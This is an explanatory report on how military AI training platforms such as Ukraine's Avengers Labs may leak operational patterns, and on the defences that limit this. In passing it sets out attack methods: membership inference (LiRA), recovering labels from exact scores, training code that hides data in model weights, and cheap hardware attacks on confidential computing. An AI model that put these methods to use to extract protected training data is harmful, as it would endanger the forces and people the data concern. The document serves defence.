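# How military AI training platforms can reveal operational patterns, and how the leakage is limited

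## Military AI training platforms and the patterns their data hold

A military AI training platform is a controlled computing environment in which outside developers train AI models on data they cannot download. Armed forces build these platforms because they own recordings that no company could gather, above all drone footage from combat, while much of the engineering talent is in companies and allied countries. Ukraine opened the best-known platform, Avengers Labs, to its own defence companies in 2026 and agreed that August to admit British ones. Russia announced a similar service in October, and the Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data.

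The arrangement keeps the footage inside the platform, but people outside may obtain the model trained on it, send it queries or watch it operate. From what they see, they may be able to infer an *operational pattern*, which is a regularity in how a force acts, such as its tactics, sensor coverage, timing or unit behaviour. An *observer* is anyone who sees output from the platform or the model, whether a partner, contractor, colleague or enemy.

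### Training and querying a model

Such a platform usually produces a detector, a model that takes in a video frame and outputs a set of boxes, each with a label ("tank", "reconnaissance drone") and a confidence between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the model's *weights*, the numbers (often millions) that together determine its behaviour.

Training needs annotated frames, meaning frames on which people have already marked the right answer. The training program runs a batch of frames through the model, measures how far the model's boxes fall from the human ones, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that makes the error smaller. Then it takes the next batch. For frames x₁ to xₙ with correct annotations y₁ to yₙ, the program is looking for weights θ that make the average error small:

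L(θ) = (1/n) · [ ℓ(f(x₁; θ), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ; θ), yₙ) ]

Here f(x; θ) is the model's answer to frame x, and ℓ measures how wrong that answer is. Each training step replaces θ with θ − η·∇L(θ), with L taken over the current batch. The gradient ∇L lists how steeply the error rises with each weight, and the small number η scales the step. Developers keep some annotated frames out of training and judge the model by its score on these validation frames.

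Every training frame contributes a term to that sum and so influences the weights, which is why leakage is possible. Most of this influence adds up to general regularities that the developer wants the model to learn, such as what a tank looks like from above. The model also learns some regularities that the developer didn't intend. If nearly all the pictures of artillery come from one sort of camera at one time of day, the model will probably do better on artillery under those conditions, and a person who tests it can notice the difference. A model may also retain specific training records, which researchers call *memorisation*. Trying to determine whether a given record was in the training data is called *membership inference*, and estimating a fact about the training data as a whole, such as the share of night-time images, is called *property inference*.

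The weights normally stay fixed after training, and people use the model by sending it a frame and reading the answer. Someone who can do this without seeing the weights has *black-box access*. Someone who holds the weights has *white-box access* and can also query the model as often as they like without anyone counting the queries.

### A job on Avengers Labs

Avengers Labs belongs to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, whose Center for Innovation and Development of Defence Technologies built both it and DELTA, the battle-management system in which Ukrainian units pool data from their drones and other sensors. The ministry's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* puts the dataset at 5 million annotated frames, most of them from DELTA. The ministry adds new frames when they have practical value in combat. The frames show tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and aerial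 targets, including Russia's Shahed attack drones. A detector that the ministry trained on these frames already processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and, according to the ministry, finds 70% of enemy targets in real time.

The 5 million frames are a small selection. Euromaidan Press reported in *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* that more than 9,000 Ukrainian drones are in the air, bringing back many terabytes of footage daily. At the launch in March, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reported millions of annotated frames from tens of thousands of combat flights in *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield*. The ministry's figures imply that an average flight contributed somewhere between fifty and a few hundred frames. Frames from the same flight share a crew, a place and an hour, so removing one from the dataset removes very little information, because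 its neighbours carry nearly the same information.

Ukraine's Cabinet of Ministers set the terms for company access in Resolution No. 310 of 12 March 2026, which the Ukrainian law firm Asters summarised in *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector* (2026). A company sends a proposal to the ministry, which has 30 days to review it. The ministry rejects applicants that have owners or managers tied to Russia, own businesses there, are under sanctions, or are located or operating in occupied territory. Approved companies sign an access agreement covering the territory and term of use, confidentiality, liability, subcontractors and how the ministry will monitor compliance. Access is free for Ukrainian companies. Foreign defence ministries can also gain access through a treaty or a software access agreement.

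Then the work starts, and it runs roughly as follows.

1. The company's engineers write two pieces of code on their own machines, one to train the model and one to validate it, and submit both to the platform. Yurii Myronenko, the ministry's inspector general, described this step to UNITED24 Media for *How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI*.
2. The ministry makes available the part of the data that fits the task. Ruslan Prylypko of the volunteer technology group Aerorozvidka gave the think tank CEPA the example of a company building a Shahed interceptor: it needs thousands of Shaheds from different angles and no pictures of tanks or trenches.
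3. The platform runs the code on those frames, in the loop described above. The engineers never handle the footage.
4. Out come a model and its scores. If the scores disappoint, the engineers change their code and submit again, and in ordinary machine-learning practice they do this many times.

According to Asters, the resolution bars any direct access to the ministry's databases that would let someone extract, copy or pass on the content. UNITED24 Media adds that the platform follows security guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and undergoes a yearly outside audit. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, reported that the ministry also anonymises the data and delays their release to avoid endangering people who are still fighting.

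The delay seems inconsistent with a March report in Defense News, *Ukraine opens battlefield AI data to allies in world first move* (2026), which described datasets that partners could use and that the ministry updated in almost real time. Perhaps the ministry's own staff see new frames while outsiders see older ones, or perhaps the ministry tightened the rule when foreign companies were about to arrive. Livingstone doesn't give the length of the delay or list what the ministry removes, and the value of both measures depends on those details.

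These protections guard the database, and the vetting concerns the company, but the finished model is separate from both. The terms that Asters lists do not include a *release review*, which is a check of a trained model for leakage before it leaves the platform or gains new users, though the ministry could add one to any access agreement as a form of monitoring. It is also unclear whether a model that has memorised a frame counts as a copy of that frame, and the ban on copying predates any public test of the question on this platform.

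### Other platforms and the British agreement

Ukraine runs a second platform, Brave1 Dataroom, which opened in January 2026 under Brave1, the state's defence-technology cluster. The Ministry of Defence created it with other Ukrainian state bodies and the US data-analysis company Palantir. More than 100 Ukrainian companies use it, mainly to build systems that find and intercept drones, according to the ministry in *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. Its collection of visual and thermal recordings of aerial targets is narrower than that of Avengers Labs, but the recordings span different weather, times of day and sensor systems. This variety helps developers train better systems, but it also shows the conditions under which Ukraine can and cannot see a drone coming.

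Britain became the first foreign partner of Avengers Labs. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy and Prime Minister Andy Burnham signed an AI partnership in Kyiv on 24 August 2026. The UK government said in *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* that the data came from thousands of daylight cameras and infrared sensors across the battlefield. The *Joint Declaration of Intent* that the two leaders signed commits each side to respect the other's sovereignty over its data and allows them to share the results with trusted allies by mutual agreement. It creates no legal obligations, so the protection of the data depends on the platform itself and on any agreements the two sides sign later.

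On 25 September the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the platform. Livingstone reported that the ministry was particularly interested in technology that keeps working when communications are poor or satellite navigation is unavailable. This matters for leakage because a drone that cannot count on a radio link has to carry its model on board. British interest may go beyond drones. Rozouvan (2026), in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*, quoted a defence source as saying that Britain was also considering the data for decision support. Denmark followed in November with a letter of intent on defence AI and data, and Singsit (2026), in *Ukraine, Denmark agree on defence AI cooperation, Avengers Labs access*, reported that the deal included access to the platform.

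Public information about the Russian platform comes from Russian state media. Sputnik, in *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026), relayed a defence ministry statement on 12 October. According to the ministry, developers of unmanned systems get access to a repository of processed footage from first-person-view drones and from other multirotor and fixed-wing aircraft, and more than 40 organisations have joined. The ministry mentioned certified protection systems, encryption and authentication. These control access and protect the data from interception, but they don't limit what a finished model reveals. In March, analysts had told Euromaidan Press that Russia was well behind Ukraine in consolidating its battlefield data. The October statement suggests that the gap has narrowed, but it is weak evidence of how well the service works because the ministry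 is promoting its own service.

### Whether the trained models leave

Who holds the model's weights is one of the most important factors in how much a platform can leak. If the weights stay on a Ukrainian server, an outside company has at most black-box access, which the ministry can cut off. A company that takes its own copy has permanent white-box access, and later changes to the platform's rules cannot affect that copy.

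Models leave the platform for use at the front. The ministry describes two common uses for models trained on the Avengers dataset. In one, an operator picks a target and the drone steers itself through the last stage of flight. In the other, the drone enters an assigned area, looks for a target on its own and acts according to the logic of its mission. For at least the second use, the natural design is to store the model's weights on the drone. RBC-Ukraine reported in *Britain to test drone AI on Ukraine's Avengers Labs platform* (2026), citing a ministry statement, that more than 30 Ukrainian companies use the platform and that three developments tested there are already in successful use on the battlefield.

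It is much less clear whether a foreign company may keep the weights. The September statement ruled out any download or transfer of data but did not mention models. Asters' account of the resolution separates models from data. It lists AI models, databases and computer programs among the "military-purpose goods" that the project produces, and notes that the ministry may export such goods with a permit from the State Export Control Service. This could mean that models stay in Ukrainian hands by default and that each export needs a permit. It could also be an ordinary sales clause, in which case each company's access agreement would determine who keeps that company's own model.

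Britain clearly expects to bring some of the results home. Ministers in London spoke of strengthening sovereign capability, and "co-developed models" are expected under the joint declaration. One pilot under the same partnership uses Ukrainian data and British technology to turn buried fibre-optic cables into a sensor for guarding bases. In August it was about to go into service at a British defence site, so products of Ukrainian data can be used outside Ukraine. But the UK government did not connect the pilot to Avengers Labs, and buried cables yield no video frames, so it proves little about the platform's models.

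The uncertainty may matter less to a security planner than it seems. Even a model that Ukraine never shares is carried over Russian lines in drones, and some of those drones come down intact, so Russian forces could recover it.

### What counts as an operational pattern

Foreign companies want this data because a model needs real combat footage to learn what soldiers and equipment look like in war and how they behave, Reuters explained in *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026). Most of the soldiers and equipment in the frames are Russian, but every frame also records information about the side that filmed it, including where the drone was, how high it flew, at what hour, and what its crew thought worth filming. According to Defense News, the missions in the Ukrainian data include hundreds of types of weapons, unit formations and targeting techniques. A drone developer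 for Ukraine's National Guard who goes by "Walrus" told Euromaidan Press that security is the primary concern because training footage can contain highly sensitive information about "area of operations, tactics and targeting".

Three invented examples show the range.

The training data can reveal a tactic, for example that an attack drone usually arrives a few minutes after a reconnaissance drone has passed over. Soldiers who know this will scatter when they see the reconnaissance drone.

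One example of a *sensor-coverage fact* is that a stretch of the front has plenty of daylight cameras but hardly any thermal ones. An enemy who knows this will move there at night.

In one example of a *unit habit*, a brigade's drone crews change shift at the same time every morning and have nothing in the air for half an hour.

An enemy could act on any of these patterns without knowing a name, coordinate or serial number. No single frame shows any of them, and the gap at the change of shift is a period with no footage.

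Training data also reflects what a force has learned to recognise. Russian crews fit their vehicles with cages, improvised armour and camouflage, and CEPA points out that a model trained on older pictures may fail to detect a tank modified in this way. The crews can learn something about Ukraine's training data from how a drone responds to a newly disguised vehicle. If the drone does not target the vehicle, they have some reason to think the disguise works. If it heads straight for the vehicle, they can suspect that Ukraine already has pictures of the disguise.

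### Who sees what

People stand at very different distances from the data, and a safeguard that stops one observer may do nothing about another.

| Observer | What they see | Kind of access | What they might infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform developer, whose code runs on the data | Their own code, the scores, error messages, and whatever description of the data the platform provides | No footage to take away; results from repeated jobs | Which targets and conditions the data cover well or thinly |
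| Model holder | The weights | White-box | Anything the weights retain, possibly including traces of single records |
| Ordinary user, such as a drone operator or an analyst | Answers to the frames they submit | Black-box, often with limits on use | Where the model is strong, weak or oddly confident |
| Enemy who captures a device | The hardware and, if they can read its memory, the weights | White-box at best; black-box if the device runs but its memory is locked | What a model holder could infer, from one version of the model, plus the capabilities of the sensor |
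| Enemy who watches a device act | Its movements and timing, and what it attacks or ignores | No direct queries, though the enemy controls some of what the device sees | Tactics, and which objects the device recognises |

One person can fall under several rows. A British engineer is a platform developer during training, and becomes a model holder if they receive the weights under the access agreement. The rows also differ in how much the data's owner can do once someone has access. The ministry can suspend a developer's account or limit a user's queries, but it can't restrict what an enemy does with a captured drone. It can only ensure beforehand that the drone contains little useful information.

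The table doesn't include motive, and most leakage probably doesn't require one. An allied engineer who writes in a conference paper that the detector "struggles with thermal images of artillery" unintentionally reveals a fact about sensor coverage.

### Harmless items that are secret together

Secrecy rules have long had to deal with facts that are harmless alone but revealing together. In the US, this problem is called *classification by compilation*. Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, officials may classify a collection of individually unclassified items if it reveals an additional association or relationship that would itself qualify for classification and that the individual items don't already reveal. The shift change is a good example, because an enemy could learn from one time-stamped frame only that a camera was on at 5:40, but could learn when the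 cameras are off by sorting ten thousand frames by hour.

The best-known public case involved Strava, a company whose app records runs and bicycle rides. In November 2017 it published a world map that combined about a billion of its users' activities, without names, and showed heavily used routes as bright lines. In January 2018 Nathan Ruser, an Australian student, pointed out that the map revealed military bases in places like Syria and Afghanistan, where soldiers ran laps around the perimeter and hardly anyone else used the app. The combined activities showed the outline of a base and the routes people habitually took in and around it, which a single anonymous jog would not have done. In August 2018 the Pentagon barred its personnel from using location features on phones, watches and trackers in operational areas.

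Compiling a map took a company with a billion records, and interpreting it took a person who knew where to look. AI makes both tasks easier. In 2026 the Pentagon removed 25 years of unclassified weapons-testing reports from public view, out of concern that adversaries could use AI to combine them into detailed profiles of the weapons' vulnerabilities. The OECD's AI incident monitor describes the case in *Pentagon Removes Public Access to Weapons Testing Reports Over AI-Driven Security Risks*. It lists the case as a hazard because nobody has shown that an adversary actually did this. Software wrote the summary, so it is better evidence for the withdrawal and its stated reason than for any finer detail. The concern is still about compilation, since each report was fit to publish in its year and the judgement changed because AI made the reports easier to combine.

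Armed forces guard against compilation partly by dividing information into *compartments*, each open only to people with a specific need to know its contents. Training a model instead combines millions of frames from many units and keeps what they have in common, much as the Strava map did with jogging routes. The model can therefore be more sensitive than any single frame it was trained on, and an official who clears the dataset frame by frame would miss this added sensitivity.

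A trained detector may reveal less than a map of routes, which shows every route, because training favours information that lowers the detector's error. Knowing the hour at which a brigade changes crews does not help a detector identify objects, so the weights may hold little trace of that hour unless it affects how things look in the images. The mix of thermal and daylight images directly shapes what the model can do, so sensor coverage should leak more readily from a detector than shift times do. The order could well reverse for a model trained to plan missions, where timing is part of the task.

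## What a sealed training environment stops and what it lets out

A well-built training platform vets its users, cuts the training machines off from the network, forbids downloads, encrypts the machines' memory and logs what everyone does. Each barrier stops a different kind of person, but they all protect the frames better than they protect the patterns in them.

*Vetting* keeps a hostile company from becoming a platform developer. Ukraine checks a company's owners, managers and any sanctions against it, which should expose a Russian front company but won't reveal that Russian hackers control an honest engineer's laptop.

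Cutting the network prevents the developer's code from sending frames anywhere while it runs, even if an honest developer has unknowingly used a tampered software library.

The download ban stops the developer from taking frames away afterwards, but the trained model that the platform exists to produce is also a file.

*Encrypted memory* protects against the machine's operator, who is not in the earlier table of observers. The operator could be a cloud company's administrator or a technician with a key to the server room. Encryption does not protect against the developer, whose code has to read the frames to train on them.

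*Logging* lets the ministry find out later who ran which code on which frames, and notice a company that submits four hundred jobs where others need forty. It doesn't block anyone, and it doesn't record what happens to the model weights after they leave the environment.

No barrier on this list affects an enemy who captures a drone or watches one fly.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is hardware protection that keeps a program's data secret even from whoever runs the computer. In an ordinary data centre, software called a hypervisor divides each computer into virtual machines for different customers and can read the data in all of them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how Intel and Nvidia hardware prevents this. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor never holds, and traffic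 to the graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the training, is also encrypted. The data's owner can check the setup remotely through *attestation*, in which the hardware signs a description of the software it has loaded. The owner sends the data only if the description matches the software they approved.

The protection is weaker inside the GPU. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) notes that GPU memory holds a model's weights unencrypted, behind access controls, and that a single unprotected component compromises the whole system's protection. It estimates that the protection adds 10–20% to the delay when models answer queries. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of cryptography and AI, calls the overhead substantial for training on large datasets.

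Attackers with physical access have beaten these systems using increasingly cheap equipment. Earlier work put the cost of intercepting traffic between a server's processor and its memory at about $170,000. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) did it for under $1,000 with second-hand parts. They extracted a signing key from a fully updated Intel machine and used it to forge attestations, which let them pass Nvidia's check while running GPU jobs without protection. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) cut the cost of parts to $159 with a device that takes minutes to install. They list data-centre insiders, tampering during delivery and government compulsion as ways an attacker could get physical access.

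The manufacturers don't promise to stop physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out a fix because such attacks are outside what the product is meant to resist. Some attacks need no physical access. *Mior* (2026) demonstrates a software-only attack that lets a malicious hypervisor read protected memory on AMD machines, and *SKYFALL* describes another way for privileged software to extract data from them.

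A defence ministry would probably buy these same commercial chips, so the results apply directly. How much they matter depends on who runs the building. In a guarded military data centre, few people could install such a device, and the ministry has already cleared those people. A ministry that rents servers abroad, out of missile range, relies much more on the hardware. It can reduce the risk by accepting only processors it knows are in a secure place, a measure some services are adopting, according to Chuang and colleagues.

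Even flawless hardware would not limit what the finished model reveals, because the same code and data would produce the same model on an unprotected machine, with the same traces of the data in it. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, the trained model is the only thing that discloses information about the training data in confidential training. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) likewise notes that protected hardware doesn't stop sensitive inputs from leaking through a model's outputs.

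### What has to come out

A platform that released nothing would be secure and useless. Developers need most of the following.

| Output | Why the developer needs it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The model, or its answers | It is the product | Whatever the weights retain, or whatever queries can bring out |
| Loss curve, the average error as training goes on | To see whether more training would help | Little as an average; which frames are unusual if the platform reports each frame separately |
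| Scores for each target class | To see what to improve | Which targets and conditions the data cover thinly |
| Error messages | To repair code that crashes | File names, sensor labels, frame counts |
| Class list | To know what the model must tell apart | Which equipment and disguises the force has catalogued |
| Dataset size | To choose a model and a training time | Roughly how often the force has filmed a target |

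The harm from a class list depends on how detailed it is. The broad classes in the Ukrainian data are already public, so a list at that level reveals nothing new. A class named "tank with the new roof cage" would reveal to Russian crews that Ukraine has collected enough pictures of the cage to train on.

Loss curves are fairly safe to release if they are averaged across records. *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods* (2024) tracked the error on individual training records. The records most exposed to membership inference were the ones the model got badly wrong at first and later fitted closely. A separate curve for each frame would therefore show an attacker which frames are most vulnerable.

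Error messages are an easily overlooked source of leaks. If a training job crashes on a damaged picture and the message includes the file name "unit12_0540_thermal", the developer learns that a certain unit had a thermal camera running at 5:40. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, faces the same problem in a service that lets companies train models on each other's data without copying it. In 2025 AWS added error summaries that contain the type of error, the message and the line of code, with the option of redacting numbers, personal details or chosen strings. Redacting the numbers in the example file name would leave "unit_thermal", which still reveals the sensor. Giving every file a meaningless name before training starts would be safer.

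### Exact scores, rounded scores and pass marks

Scores can leak a lot of secret information if a developer can ask for many of them. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* (Whitehill, 2017) demonstrated this in a public competition to classify medical images. The organisers kept the correct labels of 512 test images secret and returned an exact error score for each set of guesses. Whitehill recovered all 512 labels from 98 scores without training a model. Each image had three possible labels, so the full set contained 512 × log₂3, or about 811 bits of secret information. *On Primes, Log-Loss Scores and (No) Privacy* (2020) later showed that a single score can be enough to recover the labels if it is exact.

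Whitehill had the images and lacked only the labels. A developer on a military platform doesn't see the frames, so a recovered label ("frame 217 shows artillery") is less useful. But if the developer's own validation code computes the score, as Avengers Labs' code-submission rule appears to allow, the ministry can't be sure what it measures, so the platform should compute scores with its own code.

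It should also return fewer digits. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a scheme for competitions that releases a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set step η, and rounds it to a multiple of η. Otherwise the contestant sees the old score again. They proved that t submissions can then reveal at most

B = (1/η + 2) · log₂(4t/η) bits.

Suppose a company submits 100 jobs and gets one score between 0 and 1 for each. Exact 32-bit scores could carry up to 3,200 bits in total, and scores rounded to the nearest tenth up to 346. The Ladder with a step of a tenth is limited to 144 bits. A simple pass or fail carries at most 100 bits, or fewer than 7 if the series ends with the first pass, because the results then reveal only which attempt passed.

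Rounding scores hinders honest developers less than they may fear. If a score near 0.5 rests on 400 validation frames, chance alone typically moves it by about 0.025, so the third decimal place is noise. The second is useful mainly for comparing similar versions of a model, which coarse rounding prevents. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) gives an example in which rounding to the nearest 0.01 makes errors of 0.644 and 0.636 look the same. Reporting only pass or fail gives developers even less information, since those who fail don't learn whether the model was close. *Exploiting an Oracle that Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests* (2015) recommends adding noise to scores, limiting the number of queries and not reusing test examples, all of which can be combined with rounding.

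Rounding hides single frames much better than patterns. If a detector scores 0.8 on artillery in daylight and 0.4 on artillery in thermal images, rounding to the nearest tenth leaves the gap visible. The gap may show even if scores are reported only as pass or fail, if the thermal score fails month after month. To hide it, the ministry would have to merge the two scores, and then the developer wouldn't know that thermal images need work.

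### How much fits in a model

The weights are the largest thing that leaves the environment, and their size sets an upper limit on how much information they can carry. Assume that each of the 5 million frames takes up 100 kB and that the detector has 25 million 16-bit weights. That number of weights is realistic, since a current detector from the software company Ultralytics has 24.8 million.

| Item | Calculation | Size |
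|---|---|---|
| All the footage | 5 million × 100 kB | 500 GB |
| The model | 25 million × 2 bytes | 50 MB |
| A place and time for every frame | 5 million × 8 bytes | 40 MB |
| Share of frames for each of 20 target classes, 2 sensor types and 24 hours | 960 × 2 bytes | about 2 kB |

The model has room for about 500 frames, or one in 10,000, but it could hold the place and time of every frame in the dataset. Eight bytes per frame are enough to record the minute within a ten-year period and a position to within two metres in a country 1,300 kilometres across. The model could also hold 25,000 copies of the last row, a summary of sensor coverage. A download ban that exempts the model therefore protects the footage far better than the operational patterns.

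Ordinary training uses only part of the file's capacity to store data. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained language models on random sequences, which have no general patterns to learn, so the models could retain them only by memorising. The models stored about 3.5 bits per 16-bit weight. At that rate the detector would hold 11 MB, enough for 110 frames or for the place and time of 1.4 million. But a detector may store information at a different rate, and hostile code need not store it the way ordinary training does, so a security planner should still assume the full 50 MB.

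Releasing a smaller file lowers the limit. A developer can take a model trained on public data, keep its weights fixed and train only a small set of extra weights, called an adapter. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured 2 to 3.4 bits per trained weight for one common kind of adapter in a small language model. At that rate, an adapter with 500,000 weights would have room for only one or two frames, but it could still hold the place and time of 16,000 to 27,000 frames, or easily fit the coverage summary.

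These limits describe how much data a model could carry out. If the developer only wants a detector to find tanks, training does little to make it store coordinates. But Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov (2017) showed in *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* that a hostile developer can write training code that hides training data in a model that otherwise performs normally. They expected facts about images, such as where a camera was, to be easier to smuggle out than the images themselves because such facts take up much less space.

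The ministry should delete the place and time fields from the files before any outside code runs, because code can't leak a field it never receives. Even then, the files may still show a recognisable landscape.

### Who controls the training code

The safest arrangement is for the platform to own the training code. The developer sends only a configuration file with settings such as image size, learning rate and number of passes through the data, and the platform rejects any setting outside an approved list. This prevents the developer from running hidden instructions, but also from trying a new kind of model or training method, which may be what the ministry hoped to get from a foreign company.

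A less restrictive platform could accept the developer's model design but use its own training program and a list of permitted operations. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) recommends distrusting outside model code by default, restricting custom operations and monitoring statistics during training. It also warns against relying on a sandbox, an isolated area for running untrusted code, because a sandbox doesn't inspect the operations it permits. The developer would have to wait for someone to approve each unusual component.

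If the ministry accepts complete programs, its staff have to read them. Song and colleagues urged data holders to demand the code and understand it, but cautioned that manual inspection may miss malicious code that resembles standard techniques. People may also not inspect the code at all. In a user study in *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* (2026), most participants failed to detect or question a malicious training program. This evidence is only preliminary, and military reviewers who expect trouble should do better. Review also requires companies to reveal code they may regard as their main asset, and it takes time from engineers whom a ministry at war probably needs elsewhere.

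Rebuilding the model before release makes review more manageable, because the staff read only the final code instead of the code for every experiment. The company experiments on the platform, but none of its experimental models leave. When it is satisfied, it hands over the final code, the staff review it, and the platform trains a fresh model from it for release. Attestation can also provide evidence that the approved code, and nothing else, produced the released file. The extra training run costs the company money and delays the release, and the new model may score slightly differently from the one it chose. Rebuilding does not help if the staff miss something in the approved code, so the ministry still has to test the finished model.

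Strict approval rules create pressure to loosen them. On AWS's service, a company can't edit its training code after linking it to a joint project. It has to register a new version, and the data's owners may have to give approval again. AWS therefore recommends that owners who keep a list of approved models use wildcards in the list for the first few rounds, so that new versions don't need fresh approval. This is convenient for the developer, but it suspends the check when the code is changing most. A ministry could instead let companies debug their code on staged or declassified footage and require approval for every run on combat frames. Some faults would then appear only in the approved runs, because staged footage never quite matches footage from the front.

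## Recovering individual records from a trained model

Memorisation makes membership inference possible and also allows two attacks that aim to recover records the attacker has never seen. *Extraction* makes a language model reproduce text it was trained on, and *reconstruction* rebuilds training images. Even one recovered record can do harm, because an intelligence report may name a source and a video frame may show that a drone was watching a particular bridge.

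### Why models memorise

Thousands of similar frames teach a detector what a tank looks like in daylight, so it would recognise any one of those tanks nearly as well if that frame had been missing. A tank under a one-off camouflage net is different. No other frame shows the net, so the model may only get this one right by retaining something specific to it. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of reconstruction attacks, use a definition of memorisation that captures this difference:

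mem(i) = P(a model trained on all the data gets record i right) − P(a model trained without record i gets it right)

If models trained with the camouflaged tank recognise it 90% of the time and models trained without it 20% of the time, its score is 0.7. An ordinary tank might score 0.01.

Unusual records are also the easiest for an attacker to detect. *Optimizing membership inference attacks against low self-influence samples by distilled shadow models* (Xu and Tan, 2025) reports that the leading membership attack tends to detect records that strongly influence the model's output for them, and to miss the rest. This is a problem for armed forces because the first picture of a new weapon or the only flight over a distant airfield is both unusual and secret.

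Repeating training data makes memorisation worse. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model with one pass over a full dataset and, separately, with two passes over half of it, keeping the total amount of training the same. The AUC of their membership inference attack is the chance that it scores a random training record above a random outside record, so guessing would give 0.5. The AUC was 0.62 after one pass over the full dataset and 0.74 after two passes over the half.

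Near-duplicates, such as frames from one drone flight, probably have a similar effect. They can also make the definition above misleading because, even if the model has memorised the scene, a single frame's score is close to zero while similar frames remain in the dataset. A reviewer should compare models trained with and without the whole flight.

*Fine-tuning*, or training an existing model further on a smaller, specialised dataset, combines several of these risks. The dataset is small, developers often train on it several times, and its records are used last in training. Hayes and colleagues found that records used late in training were generally easier to detect.

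A model can memorise training records even when it is trained carefully. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) found that language models memorised rare sequences early in training, long before they began to do worse on new text, even when the models were much smaller than their datasets.

### Testing whether a record was in the training data

In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) introduced the attack and tested it on models trained by Google's and Amazon's commercial services. One of their datasets held hospital discharge records, so just learning that a person's record was in the dataset reveals that the person was a patient.

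In a military version, Russian forces might intercept a Ukrainian drone's video feed. If they could tell that a frame from it was in the Avengers dataset, they would know that the recording had survived and that the ministry thought it useful in combat. They would also have reason to assume that Ukraine had studied whatever the frame shows.

The simplest test is whether the model's error on the frame is unusually low. But a clear picture of a tank in an open field produces a low error whether or not the model was trained on it. The *likelihood-ratio attack* (LiRA) corrects for how easy each record is. For a classifier, which assigns one label to each picture, it works as follows.

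1. The attacker collects data similar to the training data and trains many shadow models, half of them with the candidate record and half without it.
2. For each shadow model, the attacker takes the confidence p in the correct label and computes φ = log(p / (1 − p)). This is a rescaled form of the model's loss on the record, −log p, and its values roughly follow a bell curve.
3. The attacker fits one bell curve to the scores of the models trained with the record (mean μ₁, standard deviation σ₁) and another to the scores of those trained without it (μ₀, σ₀).
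4. The attacker computes φ for the target model and compares the heights of the two curves at that point:

Λ = N(φ; μ₁, σ₁²) / N(φ; μ₀, σ₀²)

If Λ exceeds a chosen threshold, the attacker concludes that the record was in the training data.

If a target model is 97% confident about the camouflaged tank, φ is about 3.5. Suppose φ averages 4 (98% confidence) in shadow models trained with the frame and 1 (73%) in those trained without it, and both standard deviations are 1. Λ is then about 19, so the model's confidence is about 19 times as likely if the frame was in the training data as if it was not. For an ordinary tank, the two averages might be 4 and 3.8. The same 97% confidence then gives a Λ of about 0.9, and the attacker learns almost nothing.

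Researchers often train 256 shadow models for this attack. A state could train that many detectors, but could hardly train that many large language models. The attacker also needs suitable data to train them on. Russia films the same front as Ukraine, but its footage mostly shows Ukrainian vehicles.

### Why false alarms matter so much

An enemy might hold 10,000 candidate images, 100 of which were in the training data. If an attack correctly flags 10% of those 100 (its *true-positive rate*) and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 9,900 (its *false-positive rate*), it flags 10 training images and about 10 others, so about half of its flags are right.

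By comparison, an attack that is right 70% of the time on both members and non-members would flag 70 real members but also 2,970 other images, so fewer than one flag in 40 would be correct. Average accuracy would still rank this attack above the more useful one, because on a test set with equal numbers of members and non-members it would score 70% and the more useful one only 55%.

Researchers prefer to report the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, usually 0.1%. According to *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025), this practice also fits European and British guidance on data protection.

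The share of candidates that really were in the training data, π, matters as much as the quality of the attack:

share of flags that are right = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. If the enemy knows which brigade's footage went into the dataset and can narrow the candidates until one in ten was in the training data, the first attack's flags are right 92% of the time. If only one in a thousand was, they are right 9% of the time. An intelligence service could well think a flag worth a reconnaissance flight even if such flags are right only half the time.

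### What recent tests found

The 10% in the example is realistic for a model trained without much care. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, attacked classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a public set of 60,000 small images of animals and vehicles. With the training setup from earlier research, LiRA found 10.3% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. When they trained as a careful developer would, with more varied image distortions and other standard measures against overfitting, the rate of members found fell to 2.7%. When they also started from a model already trained on public photographs, it fell to 0.5%.

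With these measures, accuracy on new images rose from 93.6% to 97.0%. Jebreel and Sánchez also point to an easily computed warning sign of leakage, the ratio of a model's loss on new data to its loss on training data. The ratio was 71 for the CIFAR-10 model that leaked most and 1.4 for the best protected one.

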